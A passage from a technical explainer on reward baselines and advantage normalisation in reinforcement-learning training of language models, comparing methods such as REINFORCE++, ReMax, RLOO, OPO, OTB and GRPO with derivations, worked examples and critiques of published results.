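The baseline that takes the least compute is the average of all rewards seen so far in training, which *Back to Basics* traces to Williams. It needs no extra responses. Past rewards have shaped the current parameters, but given those parameters, the new response is sampled independently of the past rewards, so the proof applies.

The weakness of using the average reward as the baseline is that prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, which differs from each prompt's expected reward by 0.4. The mean squared advantage is 0.25, the sum of the reward's variance within a prompt, 0.09, and the baseline's squared error, 0.16. If the size of $S$ is unrelated to the reward, the noise within prompts is nearly three times what it would be with each prompt's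 own expected reward as the baseline.

REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the same weakness. It can work with one response per prompt, and it subtracts the mean reward of the current batch, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. Each response's own reward contributes $1/N$ of the mean of $N$ rewards, so subtracting the mean scales the average gradient by $(N-1)/N$, which is close to 1 when $N$ is large. As the policy improves, the batch mean also follows its current rewards more closely than an average over all of training would.

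Hu and colleagues argue that using a single number for all prompts helps, because comparing several responses to the same prompt encourages the model to overfit that prompt. In their most striking test, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. GRPO reached 95% on those questions, but on the 2025 AIME it solved none at the first attempt and 0.4% within sixteen attempts. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training questions, and on the 2025 AIME it solved 2.5% at the first attempt and 40% within sixteen.

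The gap is large, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group. In a comparison on chat prompts that included more methods, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 on a benchmark of difficult user requests, RLOO 44.6 and GRPO 46.8. RLOO and GRPO both use a baseline for each prompt, but RLOO scored lower than REINFORCE++ and GRPO scored higher, so the scores don't show that such baselines are harmful. For reasoning tasks, Hu and colleagues themselves propose a variant that subtracts the group mean and then normalises over the batch. If the groups are the same size and every response counts equally, subtracting the batch mean has no effect, because the advantages already average zero.

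### The greedy response

ReMax, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each prompt its own baseline by generating one extra response greedily, taking the most probable token at every step. It subtracts this response's reward but does not train on the response. The greedy response depends only on the prompt and the parameters, so the gradient stays unbiased. Hu and colleagues define the greedy response as the most probable complete response, but greedy decoding does not always find that one.

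With a verifier that gives rewards of 0 or 1, the greedy response's reward is a baseline of either 0 or 1, so it can't match a success rate in between. The squared advantage is 1 when the sampled and greedy responses get different rewards, and 0 otherwise. In the toy example with "What is 7 + 5?", the greedy response is "It's 12", which earns a reward of 1. Half of the sampled responses are wrong, so the mean squared advantage is 0.5, the same as with no baseline. Using the true expected reward as the baseline would give 0.25.

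ReMax does better on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When the success rate is 90% and the greedy response is correct, the mean squared advantage is 0.10, compared with a minimum of 0.09. If the greedy response is wrong, the mean squared advantage is 0.90.

### The other responses in the group

RLOO does without the extra response by using the leave-one-out baseline:

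$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

*Back to Basics* credits this estimator to Kool and colleagues (2019). Each response is used as a training example and as part of the baseline for the others. The gradient is unbiased because $b_i$ leaves out response $i$.

The group mean $\bar R$, which GRPO subtracts, includes response $i$. The two baselines are closely related:

$$R_i-b_i=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

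Take a group of four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Response | Reward | Leave-one-out baseline | Leave-one-out advantage | Group mean | Group-mean advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Averaged over the group, the leave-one-out gradient is

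$$\hat g_{\text{LOO}}=\tfrac14\Big(S_1-\tfrac13S_2-\tfrac13S_3-\tfrac13S_4\Big)$$

and the group-mean gradient is

$$\hat g_{\text{mean}}=\tfrac14\Big(\tfrac34S_1-\tfrac14S_2-\tfrac14S_3-\tfrac14S_4\Big)=\tfrac34\,\hat g_{\text{LOO}}$$

In general, subtracting the mean of a group of $G$ samples multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$. This is a bias, but it is the same for every prompt and doesn't change the gradient's direction, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates for it. Han and Hu conclude that RLOO and Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, are practically the same algorithm. This holds only if all groups have the same size. In a batch with groups of 2 and 16, subtracting the group mean would multiply the small groups' gradients by 1/2 and the large groups' by 15/16.

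### What it costs to estimate the baseline

The leave-one-out mean is itself noisy. If the rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $G-1$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/(G-1)$. It is independent of $R_i$, so the two variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_i-b_i)=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{G-1}=\sigma^2\,\frac{G}{G-1}$$

With RLOO, the variance of the advantage is twice what it would be with a known expected reward when there are two responses, 14% higher with eight and 1.6% higher with 64. Subtracting the group mean instead lowers the variance to $\sigma^2(G-1)/G$, which is below $\sigma^2$, but it also shrinks the average gradient enough that the ratio of noise to signal is the same as for RLOO.

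For the gradient itself, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, start by rewriting the leave-one-out estimate as an average over all pairs of responses:

$$\hat g_{\text{LOO}}=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(S_i-S_j)(R_i-R_j)$$

Each pair with different rewards raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one. In the example above, only the three pairs that contain response 1 contribute. Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, and a standard decomposition, due to Hoeffding (1948), splits its error into uncorrelated parts. One part is the error of an "oracle" that knows the prompt's expected reward $V(x)$ and uses it as the baseline. The other is what the estimated baseline adds:

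$$\hat g_{\text{LOO}}-\hat g_{\text{oracle}}=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(b_i-V(x))\,S_i$$

Zhou and colleagues prove that the mean squared size of this extra part shrinks as $1/G^2$, whereas the oracle's error shrinks only as $1/G$. In large groups, estimating the baseline therefore adds almost no error to the oracle's. They also prove that if $\lVert S\rVert^2$ is uncorrelated with the reward, no baseline based on the prompt alone does better in the limit. The next section drops that assumption.

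They checked the first result on 500 arithmetic questions with three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B: a base version, an instruction-tuned version, and one with worked examples in the prompt. REINFORCE without a baseline had the largest error in every setting. The leave-one-out estimate was close to the oracle with eight responses per prompt and nearly indistinguishable from it with 32 or 64.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the exact error for a batch of $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each:

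$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2=\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

Here $c_1$ is the variance of the true gradient from prompt to prompt, and $c_2$ is the variance of the oracle's estimate from a single response. $c_3$ measures the variance added by estimating the baseline, and is the average of $\sigma^2(x)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert S\rVert^2+\lVert g(x)\rVert^2$ over the prompts.

On five datasets, Gong and colleagues measured $c_3/c_2$ at between 0.91 and 1.01. If the two constants are equal, the second and third terms add up to $c_2/(B(G-1))$. Within a prompt, $G$ responses with a leave-one-out baseline are then as accurate as $G-1$ responses with the true expected reward as the baseline, so estimating the baseline is equivalent to losing one response per prompt. In the coin-flip example, eight responses with a leave-one-out baseline give the same variance, 8.93, as seven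 with the baseline fixed at 1/2.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

Most of the cost of a training step lies in generating the responses, so suppose their total number $N=BG$ is fixed. Larger groups give better baselines but leave room for fewer prompts. Multiplying the error by $N$ shows the trade:

$$N\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2=c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}$$

The first term grows with $G$ and the last one shrinks. The minimum is at

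$$G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

The best group size therefore depends on how much the update direction varies between prompts. If it varies a lot, $c_1$ is large and using more prompts is better. If it varies little, or if the noise within each prompt is much larger than this variation, larger groups are better.

Gong and colleagues measured $c_3/c_1$ at step 150 of training, in the last four of a model's 28 layers. It was 7 for converting numbers between bases, 41 for prime factorisation, 291 for GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 507 for DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics problems). The optimal group sizes are then about 4, 7, 18 and 24. Putting their measured ratios into the formula gives the error at other sizes, relative to the lowest possible error for each dataset:

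| Responses per prompt | Base conversion | GSM8K | DAPO-Math-17k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.73 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 2.88 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 5.20 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

On the two larger mathematics datasets, any group size from 8 to 64 gives an error within about 10% of the minimum, and only very small groups give a much larger one. On base conversion, a group of 64 gives five times the minimum error.

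Such a flat curve was hard to detect in training results, as expected. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per step and group sizes from 4 to 128, running each size five times. Groups of 32 had the highest mean accuracy at all but one of the checkpoints, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they ran each setting once with a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was highest with groups of 64 when they used 1,024 or 2,048 responses per step, and with groups of 128 when they used 4,096. With 4,096 responses, all six accuracies were between 76.7% and 77.6%, too close for single runs to show which group size was best.

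Zhou and colleagues call the optimal group size universal, meaning that it does not depend on the sampling budget or the number of training steps. The formula supports this only if $c_1$ and $c_3$ stay constant, but they change with the policy. Gong and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later found that the best size can vary during training. They therefore estimate the constants from a separate pilot sample at the start, at step 25 and then every 50 steps from step 50.

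Estimating the ratio is difficult because $c_1$ is small. A simple estimate of $c_1$ is too high because it includes noise from the finite pilot groups. Correcting for this noise can make the estimate zero or negative, and the formula then gives the largest group size allowed. Gong and colleagues instead choose the group size with the lowest upper confidence bound on the gradient error. They report that this trains better models than fixed group sizes do, with a modest increase in training time.

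Zhou and colleagues also prove that a less noisy gradient gives a better bound on the final policy. The proof assumes that the gradient can be small only when the policy's expected reward is close to the best achievable (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition). This assumption fails on a prompt that the model almost never solves, where the gradient is near zero but the expected reward is far below the best achievable. The results on gradient error don't need this assumption.

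### Borrowing rewards from other prompts and earlier steps

With only two or four responses per prompt, the leave-one-out mean is a poor estimate of the expected reward. The batch mean is far more stable but ignores the differences between prompts. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, combine the two. For response $i$ to a prompt, their baseline is

$$b_i=(1-\lambda)\,\bar R_{-i}+\lambda\,\bar R_{\text{other prompts}}$$

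where $\bar R_{-i}$ is the leave-one-out mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards a common average. Let $v$ be the average variance of the leave-one-out means and $s$ the variance of the expected reward from prompt to prompt. In a large batch the best weight is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{v}{v+s}$$

The baseline relies more on other prompts when the leave-one-out means are noisier. Zeng and colleagues estimate $v$ and $s$ from the other prompts in the batch, so neither the averages nor the weight depends on the response being scored. The gradient therefore stays unbiased even though the baseline is a biased estimate of the prompt's expected reward.

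The table gives the mean squared advantage in a large batch for the earlier mix of prompts, half with a success rate of 90% and half with 10%. The ReMax value applies when the greedy response is correct on the easy prompts and wrong on the hard ones.

| Baseline | 2 responses per prompt | 8 responses per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average over all prompts | 0.25 | 0.25 |
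| Leave-one-out mean | 0.18 | 0.103 |
| Shrinkage | 0.148 | 0.102 |
| Greedy response (ReMax) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected reward of the prompt | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Shrinkage helps with two responses per prompt and makes hardly any difference with eight. ReMax does well here because every prompt is lopsided. However, it has to generate an additional response to each prompt.

Zeng and colleagues compared shrinkage with RLOO and found that it reduced gradient variance by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% in four training runs. A better estimate of the expected reward cannot fully explain the largest reduction. If $\lVert S\rVert^2$ is unrelated to the reward, errors in the leave-one-out baseline cause only about $1/G$ of the variance within a prompt, which is half with two responses and a quarter with four. The comparison used separate training runs, so the reductions may also reflect differences between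 the policies, because a more predictable policy has a less noisy gradient whatever the baseline. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the baselines on saved checkpoints, where shrinkage still gave estimates closer to the true gradient.

The gains in accuracy were moderate. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with five random seeds per setting, reached 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% with two, four and eight responses per prompt. The best of the five competing baselines reached 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%. The formula predicts that the lead shrinks as groups grow, but these results don't show that, since the lead was smallest with two responses per prompt.

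The baseline can also be estimated from rewards that the same prompt received at earlier training steps. Because the policy has changed since then, *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel smoothing, a weighted average in which the weights depend on how long ago each reward was received. Other researchers have used Kalman filters and Bayesian updating for the same purpose.

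Suppose the success rate on a prompt has risen by two percentage points per visit and is now 50%. The plain average of the prompt's last ten rewards, one per visit, lags the current rate by 0.11 on average. With sampling error included, its mean squared error is about 0.036. The reward of one other response from the current model would have a mean squared error of 0.25, so about seven such responses would be needed to match the old rewards. A longer window reduces the sampling error but increases the lag.

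Gong and colleagues prove that their baseline approaches an oracle that knows the expected reward, as measured by baseline error, gradient error and the quality of the final policy. When they trained a model on a single prompt, its test reward was comparable to the oracle's. They also report that the baseline's accuracy is not very sensitive to the window width. However, a single prompt is the most favourable case because it recurs at every step. In a single pass through a large dataset, no prompt has earlier rewards that the baseline can use.

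## Which baseline gives the least variance?

The baseline that gives the least variance is a weighted mean of the rewards for a prompt's responses, in which responses with larger log-probability gradients count for more. It differs from the prompt's expected reward when the size of a response's gradient is related to its reward.

### Deriving the optimum

For a fixed prompt, the estimate from one response is $(R-b)S$, and its variance is

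$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big]-\lVert g\rVert^2$$

A baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the true gradient $g$ unchanged, so only the first term matters. It is quadratic in $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert S\rVert^2}$$

Weaver and Tao (2013) derive the same condition in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter studied the problem at length in 2004. The weights are squared because an error in the baseline multiplies the whole gradient, and variance depends on the gradient's squared length.

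Any other baseline costs a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from the optimum:

$$\operatorname{Var}(b)=\operatorname{Var}(b^*)+(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert S\rVert^2$$

The optimum differs from the expected reward by

$$b^*-V(x)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,\lVert S\rVert^2)}{\mathbb{E}\lVert S\rVert^2}$$

The baseline that gives the least variance equals the expected reward exactly when the reward is uncorrelated with the squared gradient norm. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also gives this condition. If failed responses tend to have larger gradients, the best baseline is below the expected reward.

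### One token with two options

Suppose a response is a single token with two options and one logit, and the policy chooses the rewarded option with probability 1/4. The log-probability gradient is 0.75 for the rewarded option and −0.25 for the other. The true gradient is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Baseline | Update after the rewarded option | Update after the other option | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
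| None | 0.75 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Expected reward, 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.047 |
| Optimum, 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

All three rows average 0.1875. With the optimal baseline, both options produce exactly the true gradient, so one sample is enough. Weaver and Tao quote a formula from Dayan (1990) for this two-option case, which weights each option's expected reward by the probability of the *other* option. Here the baseline is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75.

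Using the expected reward as the baseline can even give higher variance than using no baseline. If the policy chooses the rewarded option 90% of the time, the optimal baseline is 0.1. The expected reward is 0.9, which is 0.8 from the optimum, whereas having no baseline is the same as a baseline of 0, which is only 0.1 away. The variance is therefore 64 times as large with the expected reward as with no baseline (0.058 against 0.0009). In this example, the expected reward gives higher variance than no baseline whenever the probability of the rewarded option is above 2/3.

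### Why people say the expected reward is optimal

The quantity to minimise is the variance of the gradient. Mishra and colleagues state, without conditions, that the value function is the variance-minimising baseline. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the expected reward as the baseline by minimising the variance of the objective instead. When the responses come from the current model, the objective for one response is $R-b$, and its variance is the same for every $b$, so minimising it cannot determine $b$.

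The belief may come from Weaver and Tao. Their main theorem covers tasks that never end and give a reward at every step, with later rewards discounted. For these tasks, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In a test system with three states, the best baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to very near the average at 0.99. The theorem does not cover a response that gets one reward and stops. For a single rewarded decision, Weaver and Tao confirm Dayan's formula.

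In practice, the common statement can be nearly right for long responses. For example, if we put 1,000 fair coin flips, each with its own logit, before the token with the 1/4 option, they don't affect the reward, but they add 250 to every response's squared norm. The weights become almost equal, and the optimal baseline falls from 0.75 to 0.2504. Using it instead of the expected reward then lowers the total variance by less than one part in a million.

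A real gain needs correct and wrong responses to differ in their total gradient size. With a verifier's 1 or 0, let $p$ be the success rate and $k$ the average squared norm of wrong responses divided by that of correct ones. Moving from the expected reward to the optimum then removes this share of the estimate's average squared length:

$$\frac{p(1-p)(k-1)^2}{k+p(1-p)(k-1)^2}$$

When noise far exceeds signal, nearly all of that squared length is variance.

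| Squared norm of wrong responses, relative to correct ones | Optimum at 50% success | Saving at 50% success | Saving at 10% or 90% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 36% | 17% |

So the norms have to differ by well over a factor of two before the choice of weights matters much.

### The cost of the exact weights

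Ordinary training never computes $\lVert S\rVert^2$ for individual responses, because a backward pass over a batch returns only the sum of their gradients, and the individual norms can't be recovered from it.

Huang and colleagues paid for them with an extra backward pass per response. They used the weights in a leave-one-out mean, which keeps the gradient unbiased:

$$b_i=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert S_j\rVert^2R_j}{\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert S_j\rVert^2}$$

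They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt. Their method's gradient had a noise-to-signal ratio of about 13,400, compared with 16,700 for RLOO and 14,300 for GRPO. Its accuracy was higher than RLOO's on all four test sets, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. The largest gap was on AMC23, which has 40 competition questions, so 7.5 points is three questions. They report one score per method and no spread across repeated runs.

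A training step took 67 seconds instead of about 39. Huang and colleagues consider the price low, but their own figures suggest a cheaper purchase. To cut RLOO's noise by the same 20%, one could add 25% more prompts to each batch, at a cost of roughly 10 seconds a step instead of 28. (The ratios come from separate training runs, so they also reflect differences between the policies.)

A program can avoid the second pass. For a shared baseline, the batch gradient is $\sum_i R_iS_i-b\sum_i S_i$, so the program can accumulate the two sums separately, record the norm of each $S_i$, and choose $b$ at the end. This takes memory for a second gradient, and the program must still compute each response's gradient separately. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives the optimal baseline for responses sampled from another version of the model and also gives an algorithm with a single backward pass.

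### Response length as a stand-in

A cheaper method is to guess the norms. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, assume that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and that their norms all follow the same distribution. The squared norm of a response is then proportional to its length $T_i$, and the baseline becomes a length-weighted mean:

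$$b=\frac{\sum_i T_iR_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

The method is called OPO. If one correct response has 200 tokens and three wrong ones have 400 tokens each, the plain mean reward is 0.25 and the length-weighted mean is 200/1,400 ≈ 0.14.

This mean includes the response's own reward. With equal weights, including it only rescaled the gradient. Here, including it multiplies each response's advantage by one minus the response's share of the group's tokens, a factor of 0.86 for the correct response and 0.71 for each wrong one. Longer responses are scaled down more, so the average gradient can change direction. The effect gets smaller as groups grow, and leaving each response out of its own baseline, as Huang and colleagues do, removes it.

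Hao and colleagues compared OPO with GRPO, starting both from the same fine-tuned model and averaging results over the last five checkpoints. On the first attempt, OPO solved 95.3% of MATH-500 problems and GRPO solved 95.1%. Their respective scores were 68.5% and 68.0% on AIME 2024, and 50.0% and 50.2% on AIME 2025. The clearest difference was on AIME 2025 with sixteen attempts per question, where OPO solved 85.3% and GRPO 81.3%, a gap of about one question out of 30. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so even these small differences can't be attributed to the baseline alone.

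The weakest assumption here is that all tokens have equal gradient norms. Nearly certain tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient, as in the coin-flip example with probability 0.99, so a long response made mostly of such tokens can have a smaller gradient norm than a short response made of less probable ones.

### The Optimal Token Baseline

In *The Optimal Token Baseline* (OTB), Li and colleagues replace length with the squared norm of each token's logit gradient, $\hat w_t=\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$, which was introduced earlier. These weights depend only on the token probabilities from the forward pass, so they need no extra backward pass. The substitution is well founded for the last layer, because the gradient there is the outer product of the logit gradient and the hidden state, and a normalisation step keeps the hidden state's norm roughly constant. For the other layers, Li and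 colleagues assume that the network passes gradients back equally in every direction.

By this measure, longer responses in a group had smaller totals, so weighting by length would give more weight to the responses that should get less. He and colleagues found the opposite using actual last-layer gradients, but their measure included the advantage, so the two findings are not directly comparable. It is still unclear which measure is closer to the true gradient norms over the whole network.

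Neither stand-in accounts for how token gradients combine. Suppose two binary tokens share one logit, each is 1 with probability 1/2, and the reward is 1 if both tokens are 1 and 0 otherwise. The squared norm of the summed gradient is 1 if the tokens agree and 0 if they differ, so the optimal baseline is 0.5. But the squared norms of the two token gradients add up to 0.5 for every response. Weighting rewards by that sum therefore gives the mean reward, 0.25, as the baseline, and the gradient variance is 0.094 instead of the optimal 0.063.

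OTB also changes the baseline from token to token. Let $\hat W_t=\sum_{j\le t}\hat w_j$ be the running total up to token $t$. With a single reward at the end, the baseline at position $t$ is

$$\hat B_t=\frac{\sum_i\hat W_t^{(i)}R_i}{\sum_i\hat W_t^{(i)}}$$

where the sums run over the responses in the group that have not ended by then. Here is how it develops for one correct and three wrong responses, with invented totals:

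| Token | Total, correct response | Total, each wrong response | Baseline | Advantage, correct | Advantage, each wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 600 | 20 | 60 | 0.10 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| 700 | (ended) | 70 | 0 | – | 0 |

Li and colleagues' claim that OTB assigns credit precisely is too strong, as the table shows. At each position, every response has the same baseline, whatever it has written so far. If one wrong response makes its mistake at token 50 and another at token 650, both get an advantage of −0.25 at token 100, although the second is still on course for a correct answer. A value function would distinguish them. OTB's advantages vary along a response because the weights shift, and they carry no information about which step went wrong.

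The last row shows that once only wrong responses are left, their advantage is zero, so the update does not discourage the rest of their text. The longest response in a group always gets an advantage of zero after the others have ended. Li and colleagues describe the bias from including a response's own reward in the baseline as negligible, of order one over the group size. Near the end of long responses, however, the bias depends on how many responses are still running.

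### What OTB minimises

Li and colleagues start from the actual gradient variance. With one reward at the end and a baseline that depends only on position, the exact optimum that follows from the derivation in their appendix is

$$B_t^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\;s_t\cdot S\big]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert s_t\rVert^2}$$

Computing it requires the inner products between token gradients, which is impractical, so they make two approximations.

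First, they assume that the token gradients within a response point in similar directions, and replace the inner products with the response's total $W_T=\sum_t\lVert s_t\rVert^2$. This can't hold on average because, as shown earlier, the inner product of two different tokens' gradients averages exactly zero. They also use this property themselves two steps earlier in the appendix. The reward-weighted inner products can still be positive, so the approximation may help, but it is a heuristic.

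After this step, every position has the same weights $W_T$, so the token baseline is again a single sequence-level baseline. It varies by position only because of the second approximation, which replaces $W_T$ with the running total $W_t$ on the grounds that future gradients are unknown when the model writes token $t$. But training starts only after the response is finished, and the reward in the same formula isn't known at token $t$ either.

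The appendix justifies the replacement by assuming that the responses in a group have similar totals over their remaining tokens. This assumption conflicts with the reversal in running totals between tokens 100 and 600 described earlier. Even under the assumption, the derivation gives a mixture of the running-total baseline and the plain group mean. OTB drops the group mean, although it has nearly all the weight for early tokens.

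The proof that OTB beats the sequence-level optimum compares the two on the simplified objective $\sum_t\mathbb{E}[W_t(R-B_t)^2]$, so it does not show that OTB has lower gradient variance. In the example with 1,000 idle coin flips before the decisive token, the best baseline for that token is still 0.75, because it has its own logit. Weighting by the running total of squared norms gives 0.2504, whereas weighting by the current token's squared norm alone would give 0.75.

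### How OTB trained

The training results are stronger than the theory. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to answer mathematics questions directly, and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them in up to five turns using Python code. Both runs used groups of 16 responses, each up to 8,192 tokens long, and only fresh samples. The table gives each method's highest score during training, in percent, averaged over 32 answers per question.

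| Method | AIME25, direct | AIME24, direct | AIME25, with code | AIME24, with code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 25.31 | 31.35 | 18.54 | 27.60 |
| RLOO | 24.38 | 28.96 | 20.10 | 25.00 |
| OPO | 27.29 | 35.31 | 20.83 | 29.90 |
| Sequence-level optimum | 30.10 | 33.13 | 21.15 | 30.63 |
| SimpleTIR | – | – | 26.67 | 37.91 |
| OTB | 30.31 | 37.29 | 28.13 | 41.46 |

SimpleTIR is a method for tool use that filters out invalid attempts. On AIME25 without code, the sequence-level optimum scored within 0.21 points of OTB and achieved most of OTB's gain over RLOO. With code, OTB beat the sequence-level optimum by 7 and 11 points. The row labelled as the optimum also uses the logit weights, so the comparison does not include the exact optimum that Huang and colleagues tested.

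The training curves show that only OTB remained stable to the end. Training collapsed for every other method, as the gradient norm surged and the scores fell. In the runs with code, these collapses came within about 100 steps, except for SimpleTIR's, which came later. Comparing peak scores favours a stable run, because it has more time to learn and more checkpoints from which to take the maximum. The scores in the table are therefore mostly a measure of stability, and are weak evidence of how the methods compare before any of them collapses.

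OTB also stayed stable with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, with ten turns, and with a 14-billion-parameter model. Two corrections for the mismatch between the sampling and training software helped GRPO on direct answers but not with code. OTB collapsed early when length replaced the logit weights. That version also gives the last surviving response an advantage of zero, so OTB's treatment of long responses can't fully explain its stability. The version that weights by the current token alone did worse than OTB in both settings, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that token gradients are correlated within a response. This result counts against the model of separate logits in the example above, although training scores test gradient geometry only indirectly.

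It is less clear whether lower variance kept OTB stable. The plotted gradient variance relies on estimates of each response's squared gradient norm that use the same logit weights as the baseline, so the plots can't show that the true variance fell. Measuring the variance with actual gradients on saved checkpoints, as Zeng and colleagues did for shrinkage, would show whether it did.

Li and colleagues also report that OTB performed about as well with groups of 4 as with groups of 32, while using 66% fewer tokens on direct answers and 68% fewer with code. If the number of prompts per step was the same, groups of 4 would generate 87.5% fewer responses per step. The total saving was smaller, so training would have taken about 2.7 times as many steps, or the responses would have been longer. Part of the token saving, though still large, may not come from OTB, because larger groups do not reduce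 the noise from the choice of prompts, whichever baseline is used.

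## What does dividing by reward spread or response length change?

Subtracting the group's mean reward keeps the average gradient for a prompt pointing in the right direction. GRPO then divides by two further quantities, the standard deviation of the group's rewards and the length of each response, and both divisions change what training optimises. In a group of $G$ responses with mean reward $\bar R$, the advantage of response $i$ is

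$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\hat\sigma},\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\bar R)^2}$$

The loss averages first over the tokens of each response and then over the group:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's importance ratio, which GRPO also clips. On fresh samples the ratio is 1, and a prompt contributes the gradient $\frac1G\sum_i(\hat A_i/T_i)\,S_i$.

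### How the standard deviation reweights prompts

With rewards of 1 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the update more for a lopsided group than for an evenly split one. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In the earlier group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, subtracting the mean gave advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. The standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO uses 1.73 and −0.58. In an evenly split group, the standard deviation is 0.5, so advantages of ±0.5 become ±1.

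In a large group, the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate. The prompt's average gradient is then $\nabla_\theta p$ multiplied by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. This multiplier is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

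REINFORCE maximises the average success rate $p$ over prompts, while GRPO with large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Raising one prompt's success rate from 5% to 15% therefore increases GRPO's objective 1.7 times as much as raising another's from 45% to 55%.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this objective and show that other weightings correspond to other functions of $p$. In large groups, the multipliers are:

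| Weighting | Objective | At 5% success | At 50% | At 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the mean only | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Average over correct responses only | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Divide by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$. They all rise with $p$, so a policy that solves every prompt maximises all of them. The choice matters when prompts compete for the same parameters or training stops early, and Davis and Recht say its practical effects are hard to guess.

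The multipliers are less extreme in groups of ordinary size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact average multiplier for any group size $G$. With eight responses, the formula gives 2.5 at 5% success and 1.9 at 50%, so the hard prompt has 1.3 times the weight of the medium one, compared with 2.3 times in a very large group.

Bay and Yearick also apply their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B attempted 64 times each. They treat every prompt as if a single logit controlled its success rate. In large groups, dividing by reward spread raises the share of the gradient that goes to prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, it raised that share from 14.3% to 17.0%.

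Their main result writes the update from one group as

$$\hat g=\hat\sigma\,(\bar S_+-\bar S_-)$$

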